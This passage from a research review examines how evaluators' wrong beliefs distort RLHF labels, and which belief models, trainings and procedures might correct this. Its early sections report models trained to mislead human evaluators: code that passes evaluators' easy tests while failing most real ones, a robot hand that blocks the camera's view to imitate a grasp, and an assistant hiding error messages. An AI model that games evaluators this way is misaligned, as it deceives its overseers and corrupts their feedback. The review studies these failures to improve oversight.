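average rating − average true worth = average overestimate − average underestimate

Moving from the best behaviour to the top-rated one raises the rating and lowers the true worth, so the difference between them (rating minus true worth) increases. This can only happen if evaluators overestimate the system more or underestimate it less.

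### When training made evaluators worse

The theory predicts that RLHF can raise ratings without improving the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small open models on two tasks with reliable answer keys. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

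For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
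|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase in errors. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on only ten students (p = 0.049).

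The programming task shows how a structural assumption can get into the reward. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and relied heavily on the results, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests available. This reward agreed with evaluators' judgements almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). In effect, the researchers trained the model on the assumption that a program works if it passes a few simple tests.

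Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which made evaluators depend even more on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

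Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The training method doesn't explain them either. When Wen and colleagues used the same method but rewarded the model for actual correctness, its answers improved, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

These models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The programming result still matters for developers who have replaced human labels with automatic checks, since the reward in that experiment was also an automatic check. It failed because the tests were too easy.

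### Can developers correct for a false belief?

Lang and Forré's proposed remedy is the belief model. In the robot example, a developer who has an accurate one knows that the evaluator thought both videos showed a grasp. Each video then gives the same equation:

1 × value of "grasped" + 0 × value of "only in front" = 10

The developer can conclude that grasping is worth 10 and no longer has to treat the second video as praise for blocking the view. But the value of "only in front" is multiplied by zero, so it could be 0, −20 or 50 without changing any label. If the training program settled on 50, the robot would be rewarded even more for holding its hand in front of the ball.

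Suppose a side camera shows the gap between the hand and the ball. The evaluator sees that the hand is only in front of the ball and gives a 0, which determines the second value. The developer can then score the original video correctly, even if the evaluator would still misread it.

Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean whatever the labels leave undetermined. A belief model is complete if no ambiguity remains about the true worth of any behaviour. This is guaranteed if adding and subtracting the feature combinations that evaluators believe they see can produce every combination that can really occur.

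This condition is much weaker than requiring evaluators to be right every time. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rates blocks of code but misses a security hole in one of them. If the reviewer never recognises a hole in any block, the ratings are equally consistent with rewarding security holes and penalising them. Adding one block in which the reviewer notices a hole resolves this ambiguity. Prior knowledge can also resolve it. If the developer already knew that only a grasp could have value, the robot would not need a side camera.

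A developer with a complete model can learn a lot from a few labels. Lang and Forré describe a child who rates four stories, and whose ratings depend only on rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. If the developer knows how strongly the child perceives each feature in each story, the four ratings are enough to calculate how much the child likes or dislikes each feature.

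In practice, nobody has an exact list of the features an evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré therefore consider belief models that "cover" the true one. A covering model can reproduce every pairing of true worth and feedback that the true model allows, though it may use different features. A covering model that is also complete leads to the right values.

But a more detailed model may also have more unknown values. For example, suppose an evaluator watches from below as a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button. From there, the evaluator can't tell a scene from its mirror image. If a covering model gives the two scenes separate values, those values are ambiguous because no label can distinguish the scenes. Requiring mirror images to have the same value removes the ambiguity, and is reasonable if the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

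Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large AI model. The original model's internal activations would provide the features, and a second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's understanding. Developers would use the second version to fit the features' values to the labels, then apply those values to the features that the original model detects. The second version could be the same model restricted to what the evaluator saw, instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or taken from an earlier, less capable stage.

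They call this stand-in the most speculative part of the proposal. A model that imitates an evaluator's answers might still represent the truth internally, in which case its activations wouldn't match the evaluator's beliefs. The proposal also requires an AI that represents what happened, even when people can't tell. Training would have to use that information without relying on the AI's account of its behaviour.

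Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical, but the earlier paper by Lang and colleagues includes a small test of the basic idea. The test used that paper's two software examples and a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the training program knew exactly. It covered four cases in which ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour, and taking the evaluator's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of them.

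In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers can't tell from the labels how much the evaluator minds suppression when the installation succeeds. The theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The test supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show that developers could estimate real people's beliefs well enough to use the method.

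### Beliefs about what the system can do

An evaluator who is right about what happened can still be wrong about what the system will be able to do after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves, so the evaluator's preference depends on how well they expect the car to drive.

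The original reward model compares two clips by adding up the reward in each. A later approach judges each action by how good it would be if the system behaved perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues instead judge each action by how good it would be if the system then behaved as the evaluator expects. The Bradley-Terry formula keeps its form, but a clip's score now adds up how much better each action is, by this measure, than the system's usual choice in that situation.

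Suppose a risky move leads to a position where the system either wins 1 or loses 1, while a safe move yields 0. An evaluator who expects the system to win 90% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained system actually wins only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2, and training on the evaluator's label has led it to make the wrong choice. An evaluator who is too pessimistic steers a capable system toward the safe move when the risky one is worth more.

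In this theory, the ideal evaluator has the beliefs that lead to the labels that produce the best system the training can achieve. This evaluator doesn't assume the system is perfect or go by its current ability. No real evaluator could be sure of having those beliefs, because they would need to know in advance how the training will turn out.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the evaluator's estimate of an action's long-term value is off by δ, the trained system's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most

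δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. For comparison, a system that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have a total of 10, so a modest error can matter a great deal if it affects a choice that the system faces again and again.

The proof assumes that evaluators compare single steps without random mistakes and that the trained system follows every preference exactly. It covers only one wrong estimate, and Dandekar and colleagues extend it to several by using the largest error. This seems safe only if the errors concern different situations. If an evaluator overrates one option by 0.5 and underrates the other by 0.5, the comparison between them is off by 1, and the limit should be 10.

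They then simulated the problem on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal in one corner and two cliff squares along the same edge. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a simulated evaluator chose between routes based on its belief about how often this happened. The table shows the average reward after training, with the result for a correct belief in bold.

| Evaluator believes the agent's moves are | Actually 0% random | Actually 10% random | Actually 30% random | Actually 50% random |
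|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | **7.92** | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | **1.47** | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

In this simulation, the correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is the agent that moved randomly 10% of the time, which did better when the evaluator assumed it made no random moves (3.11 against 1.47). That gap is far larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The size of an error was also a poor guide to the harm it did. With a perfectly reliable agent, believing that half of its moves were random did less harm than believing that 30% were.

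### Do people's beliefs really change their labels?

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real evaluators behave as this model predicts by asking people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one was faster and the other more cautious.

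People who had seen the bad driving preferred caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the bad driving would give the more cautious answers about two times in three. Neither group differed reliably from the control group, so we can't tell which video made the difference.

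The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. If the videos changed how confident people felt, they could have changed which answers were counted as well as the answers themselves. After watching a video, people were asked what skills the car still needed to learn. Those who had just seen a crash may also have been thinking more about safety in general, whatever they believed about the car's ability.

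A larger experiment changed people's beliefs about the environment instead. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, had 211 people help a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie on a map full of holes. They randomly told each participant either that the ground was firm or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw the elf walk the route, so they couldn't check what they had been told.

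People who had read that the ground was slippery thought the elf was more likely to fall, and their feedback favoured routes further from the holes whether they chose between two routes, redrew a route or placed obstacles to interrupt the elf's plan. Switching between these types of feedback therefore wouldn't have removed the effect of a false belief. A training program built on the assumption that these people knew the ground was firm could wrongly treat their feedback as a preference for longer routes.

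Shaheen and colleagues estimate that changes in the perceived likelihood of a fall account for about 56% of the warning's effect on feedback when the map showed grass, and about 33% when it showed ice. Some of the rest may have come from participants taking the warning as a hint about which route to choose. The researchers randomised the warning but not the belief, so these percentages are less certain than the overall effect.

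In both experiments, the researchers gave people a belief and then measured their feedback, but didn't train a system on that feedback. The experiments show that labels can depend on such beliefs, but not how much evaluators' existing beliefs about chatbots distort the labels developers collect.

### How accurate does the belief model have to be?

Any correction for false beliefs relies on a model of the evaluator, and that model will never be exact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied a closely related problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, in which a program infers what people value from how they perform a task, using an assumption about how people turn their values into actions. The study used demonstrations rather than ratings, but learning from either involves inferring values from behaviour.

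Their first result is that, when actions can vary continuously, a model of human behaviour can be as close to the truth as we like and still lead to badly wrong conclusions about a person's values. The proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but is unusually likely to take the actions that appear in the data. These exceptions cover such a small range of actions that the model is nearly right overall, but they include every action in the data.

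A real person is unlikely to deviate from the model in exactly the places that do most harm. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule this out, and found one under which the error stays in proportion:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

The human model's error is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the person's values. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.01, the squared error in the values is at most 0.04, and halving the model's error halves that limit.

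The condition, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that if making chocolate more rewarding has already made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding must not push that likelihood back up. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which this seemingly mild condition fails.

Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small errors in the model of these people led to small errors in the inferred values. They also recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed their model from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of these players, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

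Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for belief models. If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred values. The limit depends on how clearly the evaluators' beliefs distinguish the features.

The robot hand example shows how much a wrong assumption about the evaluator's belief can matter. Suppose the side camera gives a clear view, so the evaluator is certain that the hand is only in front of the ball and gives a 0. The developer wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw a 5% chance that the hand had grasped the ball and a 95% chance that it was only in front. Since a grasp is worth 10, the developer calculates that being only in front is worth about −0.5, which is close to the true value of 0.

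Now suppose that the side view is poor and the evaluator's belief is 90% "grasped" and 10% "only in front", which leads to a rating of 9. If the developer assumes 95% and 5%, the same size of error as before, the calculated value is

(9 − 0.95 × 10) / 0.05 = −10

The developer's error about the belief is no larger, but the error in the value is about 19 times as large. In this example, a better camera angle would help more than a slightly better model of the evaluator's beliefs.

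## Which kinds of teaching and training correct wrong assumptions?

A belief model corrects labels after an evaluator has given them, and it works only if the developer knows roughly what the evaluator believed. Training instead tries to change the belief before the evaluator labels anything. Education researchers have tested many ways of doing this with students, and psychologists have tested others with people who rate employees. Trials with people who use AI are newer, and few measure whether people get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, which matters most for evaluation.

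### Stating the misconception and refuting it

A refutation text states a misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct account. One for the evaluator who trusts any answer that cites a section of a housing act might read:

> A chatbot can cite an exact section of a law without having looked it up, though many people think it must have. A language model can write a section number the same way it writes any other words, by continuing the text with something that fits. Some chatbots do search for sources, but the source they find may not support the answer. A reader can start checking the advice by opening the citation, making sure the section exists, and reading whether it supports what the chatbot said.

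An ordinary guideline would leave out the first two sentences. An evaluator could read that shorter version, agree with it and not notice that it contradicts how they have been working.

Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, describe one theory of why the extra sentences help. According to this theory, ideas stored in long-term memory stay there. Reading the misconception and the correction close together brings both to mind, so the reader can compare them. The two ideas then compete, and a good explanation makes the reader more likely to use the correct one next time. This fits the evidence that people keep old ideas alongside new ones.

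Refutation texts have some of the strongest evidence of any method in this area. Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with a total of 10,265 participants. Most of the studies compared a refutation text with an ordinary text on the same science topic. Readers of refutation texts held more accurate beliefs afterwards, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read the refutation would be more accurate about 60% of the time.

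The average effect is well established (the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.47), but the effect of any particular text is hard to predict. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. If effects follow a bell curve, the refutation text would do worse than the ordinary one in about one new study in five. They describe the advantage as consistent, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide range. They also found no feature that explained the variation, though they tested several, such as the topic, the length of the text and the readers' level of education. A developer who writes a refutation text for evaluators therefore can't know in advance that it will work, and should test it.

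Danielson and colleagues found no sign that refutation texts widely spread misconceptions to people who had never heard of them. This is a worry because the texts repeat the misconceptions they correct.

The benefit doesn't seem to fade quickly, at least on direct questions. In the meta-analysis, the time between reading and testing made no difference to the effect. Using the corrected idea in a new context is harder. In the three experiments of *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* (2021), people read a refutation text and then a second text that brought the old misconception back to mind. The misconception interfered less when the second text came soon after the first, but not when the gap was longer. Evaluators need the correction to transfer after a gap, because they may read the guidelines days before they meet an invented citation in an answer about something else.

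A correction can also succeed on one point without changing the broader misconception. In an example from Danielson and colleagues, someone learns that whales have horizontal tail fins and fish have vertical ones, but may still not see whales as mammals. An evaluator might likewise learn that an AI can invent section numbers and still trust a drug dose it gives to two decimal places. Danielson and colleagues note that most researchers expect changing deeply rooted ideas to take longer, more interactive teaching than a single text.

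The timing of a correction may also matter. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that corrections of misinformation worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it. Many labelling tasks ask evaluators to justify their choices. If writing these justifications has the same effect, a developer should correct a wrong assumption before evaluators have spent weeks writing justifications that rely on it.

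### Making people predict before they look

Teachers have often tried to produce conceptual change through cognitive conflict, by showing students evidence that contradicts their idea and expecting them to give it up. The seven responses to anomalous data suggest that students can react in many other ways. Limón (2001), in *On the cognitive conflict as an instructional strategy for conceptual change*, argues that conflict often fails because the contradiction is obvious to the teacher but means little to the student. Besides contradictory data, students need enough knowledge of the topic to see the conflict, a reason to care about resolving it, and the reasoning skills to work out what should replace the old idea.

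Evaluators have another reason to dismiss a counterexample, which is that most beliefs about AI are about how often something happens. Suppose an evaluator thinks that 95% of a chatbot's citations are real. Even if that were true, a set of ten citations would include at least one invented citation 40% of the time, so finding one is not surprising. Finding four would be strong evidence against the belief, since the chance of that many is about one in a thousand. But the ten must be a random sample, because an evaluator can reasonably discount failures that a trainer picked as the worst ones to make a point.

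Asking evaluators to predict a result first makes it harder for them to miss a conflict between the result and their assumptions. An evaluator who has written down "nine or ten real" can't easily decide afterwards that six was roughly what they expected. The Harvard physics students who predicted a demonstration's result were later somewhat better at stating the outcome than those who only watched, but the improvement in their explanations was less clear. Making a prediction may help people see what happened without helping them understand why. Taking a test before reading might have a similar effect. Danielson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who did so performed better afterwards, although refutation texts worked better than ordinary ones with or without the test.

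*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop on AI for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. After a lesson on how language models work and fail, each small group received a goal and a prompt. The pupils predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

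Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the researchers did not tell the pupils that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Trained pupils accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, and untrained pupils accepted 67%. When trained pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. Trained pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, as they should have. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

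This is one of the few trials in which people judged AI answers after training, but it wasn't randomised. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. The trained classes may already have been better at science. The workshop also mixed prediction with explanation and practice, so nobody can tell which part had the effect.

### Practising against a shared standard

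Companies have long had managers who rate the same work differently. Frame-of-reference training tries to give raters a common standard. Trainers define each quality that raters will score and describe good, average and poor work for each one. Raters then score practice examples, usually recordings of people at work. Finally, the trainers show them experts' scores and explain the differences.

Frame-of-reference training addresses wrong structural assumptions fairly directly, because raters learn where and why their reading of the evidence differs from the experts'. In a meta-analysis, *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found that it improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. Roch and colleagues (2012) found a smaller average of 0.50 in their update, *Rater Training Revisited*. That is still larger than the average for refutation texts,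 though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the outcomes differ. In many of these studies, students in laboratories rated recordings soon after the training, so it is less certain how long the benefit lasts in a real job.

An older approach taught raters to avoid typical errors, such as giving everyone high scores or letting one good quality influence all the other ratings. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that raters trained this way showed fewer of these patterns but rated less accurately. They had learned to produce ratings that looked unbiased. Similarly, evaluators who are told that people overrate long answers could easily start marking long answers down, including those that are long because they are complete.

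Frame-of-reference training seems to resemble labelling more than any other method from outside AI does. Evaluators already score outputs against written criteria, and a developer could add practice items with expert verdicts and reasons. But there appears to be no trial of the full procedure with people who judge AI, and a developer would need to address two difficulties.

"Accuracy" in this research means agreement with experts. If the experts share a wrong assumption, evaluators will learn it from the training, and their labels will become more consistent without becoming more correct. Practice items should therefore have answers that someone has checked independently, for instance by running the code or reading the statute.

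The other difficulty is choosing the practice items. If an assumption is wrong for 2% of outputs, twenty items chosen at random have a 67% chance of including none of those outputs. An evaluator who relies on the assumption will then score well and leave the training more confident in it. Trainers therefore have to pick some items on which the assumption leads to the wrong verdict and mix them with items on which it leads to the right one, so that evaluators learn when to apply it.

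### Training people against their own biases

Debiasing training targets habits of judgement common to many subjects. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people either a computer game or an instructional video about several biases, including confirmation bias. The game put players in situations that tended to draw out each bias, then gave them personal feedback and practice. Playing it reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both times.

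Those tests covered the same biases as the training, so participants may have recognised what the researchers were measuring. Sellier and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that clue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students the training either before or after an ordinary-looking business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained before the case were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which confirmed the hypothesis the case suggested.

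That is encouraging, but weak evidence that the training transfers to other tasks. Scheduling decided who took the training first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The test was also a single case that rewarded exactly what the training had taught, which was to look for evidence against the favoured option. Checking an AI's answer in an unfamiliar field is different, because reducing confirmation bias wouldn't help evaluators who overestimate how often a search exposes errors. Telling them how many planted errors they had missed might help, and would be easy to try.

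### Better discrimination or more distrust?

Training about AI's mistakes can change people in two ways that are easy to confuse. They may get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may just accept fewer answers of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates the two. It measures discrimination as

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

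where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An evaluator who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are.

The table follows an invented evaluator before training and after two possible results of it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct verdicts if the AI is right 90% of the time | Correct verdicts if the AI is right half the time |
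|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 85% | 65% |
| More distrust | 70% | 31% | 1.0 | 70% | 70% |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 31% | 1.8 | 88% | 80% |

Both kinds of training halve the number of wrong answers that evaluators accept, but the distrustful evaluator also rejects 30% of the right ones. If the AI is usually right, this makes the evaluator's verdicts much worse overall. In an experiment where half of the AI's answers are wrong, as in many of these studies, the same distrust looks like an improvement.

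Distrust may be acceptable in a safety audit, where false alarms matter less than missed dangers. In ordinary labelling it is harmful, because each correct answer an evaluator rejects becomes a training signal against good answers.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to read, or not to read, a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Across the study, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations. Students who read it seem to have learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but not how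 to recognise them.

In the French workshop, trained pupils did better on most measures, but the evidence that their discrimination improved is inconclusive. Clerc and colleagues calculated a d′ for the choice of prompts of 0.53 for trained pupils and 0.28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They think the workshop may have helped pupils act on doubts they already had, by rewriting a prompt or asking another question, which would be useful even if their discrimination did not improve. The pupils' own accounts of how well they understood AI were unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.01), so asking evaluators whether they feel better prepared is a poor way for a developer to judge training.

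Two larger trials were about persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds about a political issue. Some first read a short warning that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no noticeable benefit.

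The figure of a half depends on how one combines the topics. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by about 8 points on average, and the warning reduced that change by about 2, which suggests a reduction nearer a quarter. Either is a good result for a paragraph of text. General trust in AI fell by less than one point, within the range of chance, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was targeted. But the chatbot always argued for one side, on questions that have reasonable arguments on both. Participants had no right answers to accept, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would make people also reject right answers. Orchinik and Rand call for tests with accurate AI. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and the experiment didn't follow them afterwards.

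In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people what a language model is by having them play the part of one in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers, and then chose between pairs of responses to earn a reward, as a model does in RLHF. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended hotels and promoted some of them.

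The role-play reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%. A chatbot that persuaded half of the control group would persuade about 37% of the trained group. The estimate is imprecise, and the reduction could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, which looks more like general resistance than discernment. However, among participants who paid, trained ones gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). This is only weak evidence of discernment, because the averages leave out everyone who paid nothing. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

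Chi's remedy for category mistakes requires a better category, and the role-play might also give people one for language models. But Fan and colleagues measured what participants did with their money, not whether they could judge an answer.

### Teaching where a particular system fails

Onboarding tells evaluators which AI outputs to doubt, whereas general lessons about AI leave them to work this out themselves. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), an algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people should rely on an AI more or less than they did, and described each group in plain language. Participants studied these descriptions before they started work.

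People who had the onboarding were 5.4% more accurate on a task with images of road scenes. A simpler version of the training did not reliably help, so the gain probably came from the descriptions and not just from practice. On exam questions from MMLU, the onboarding made no difference. The AI was about 20 percentage points better than people at these questions, and participants who worked with it scored around 75% with or without onboarding. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the size of the gap between the AI and people, and to the explanations the AI was already giving. A warning about weak spots would presumably help less when people can't find the right answer themselves.

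Onboarding seems well suited to correcting human projection, because it replaces a guess based on what humans find difficult with the system's actual record. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly proposes giving the public simple reports on what to expect from a model, since few people know what a score of 85% on MMLU means for their own questions. The drawback is that this information describes only one model. An evaluator who moves to its successor may still expect weaknesses that have been fixed, and developers now release new models every few months.

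Smaller changes, such as describing an AI as a black box or showing people videos of a simulated car driving, can also shift what people expect, but the new expectations may not be accurate.

AI errors can still mislead people after longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole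 difference came from the three cases with planted errors, where it would have been about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained professionals still do much worse when the advice is wrong. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it, and untrained physicians' scores might have dropped more. The 14-point gap also overstates how far the bad advice misled people. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so some of the gap comes from help that the other physicians didn't get. A group with no advice on the three cases where the advice was wrong would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

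Training can also change the evidence an evaluator receives. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, so a chatbot may confirm an auditor's suspicion just because the auditor revealed it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in prompt writing, which was either general or focused on sycophancy. After training, the assistant copied fewer of their wrong rankings and gave better advice, but participants' errors still entered the conversation and affected the results.

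### How the methods compare

The methods with the most evidence come from outside AI, and those tested on people using AI have had smaller or less consistent effects. A sensible programme would probably combine a refutation text for each common assumption with practice on items where that assumption fails. Evaluators would make a prediction before seeing each answer and read an explanation afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on evaluators. A trial would need to include plenty of correct outputs, measure how well people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones separately from how much they distrust outputs in general, and test people again some weeks later under normal time pressure.

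The table lists the methods from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Method | Evidence that it works | Duration and transfer | Closeness to AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation texts | Strong: 76 studies, average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, varying widely | No sign of fading on direct questions; poor transfer after a delay in one set of experiments | Distant: science topics |
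| Frame-of-reference training | Strong: two meta-analyses, average gains of 0.83 and 0.50 | Often tested soon after training | Fairly close: rating work, but people's work |
| Warning about AI persuasion | Good: two experiments by Orchinik and Rand | Tested only in the next conversation | Partial: political attitudes |
| Debiasing training | Moderate: laboratory experiments and one field study | At least two months; transfer to one business case | Distant: general judgement |
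| Prediction before observation | Moderate: classroom experiments | Small gains at the end of a semester | Distant, except as part of the workshop by Clerc and colleagues |
| Onboarding to a system's weaknesses | Limited: a gain on one task and none on another | Specific to one system | Very close |
| General AI literacy lessons | Mixed: better habits in one study, more rejection of correct advice in another | Two days at most in the school studies | Close: judging or using AI answers |
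| Cognitive conflict alone | Weak: people have many ways to dismiss the evidence | Depends on whether they see a conflict at all | Distant: science lessons |

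## Can the evaluation procedure make wrong assumptions matter less?

A developer can change what evaluators see, when they see it and how their judgements count towards the final label, without training them to change their beliefs. Unlike a belief model, a better procedure should improve the labels themselves.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the context

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Several other experts checked and confirmed the match.

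Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the FBI's false match to test five fingerprint experts with 17 years of experience on average. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next year, but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. It was actually a pair that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Only one expert called it a match again. Three said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

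The hint was very strong, and because nobody re-examined old prints without it, the experiment can't show how often experts change their minds anyway. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a less extreme test, in which examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The problem extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

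Many forensic scientists recommend a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can revise this first analysis within limits, but has to document every change. An expanded version applies this to all the information in a case. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a pathologist would examine the body before learning anything else about the case.

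The evidence that context sways experts is much stronger than the evidence that sequential unmasking makes them more accurate. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) provide a worksheet for using the expanded version and argue that it reduces bias, but they don't report a trial. One experiment on the order of information suggests that recording a judgement first does little to protect the final one.

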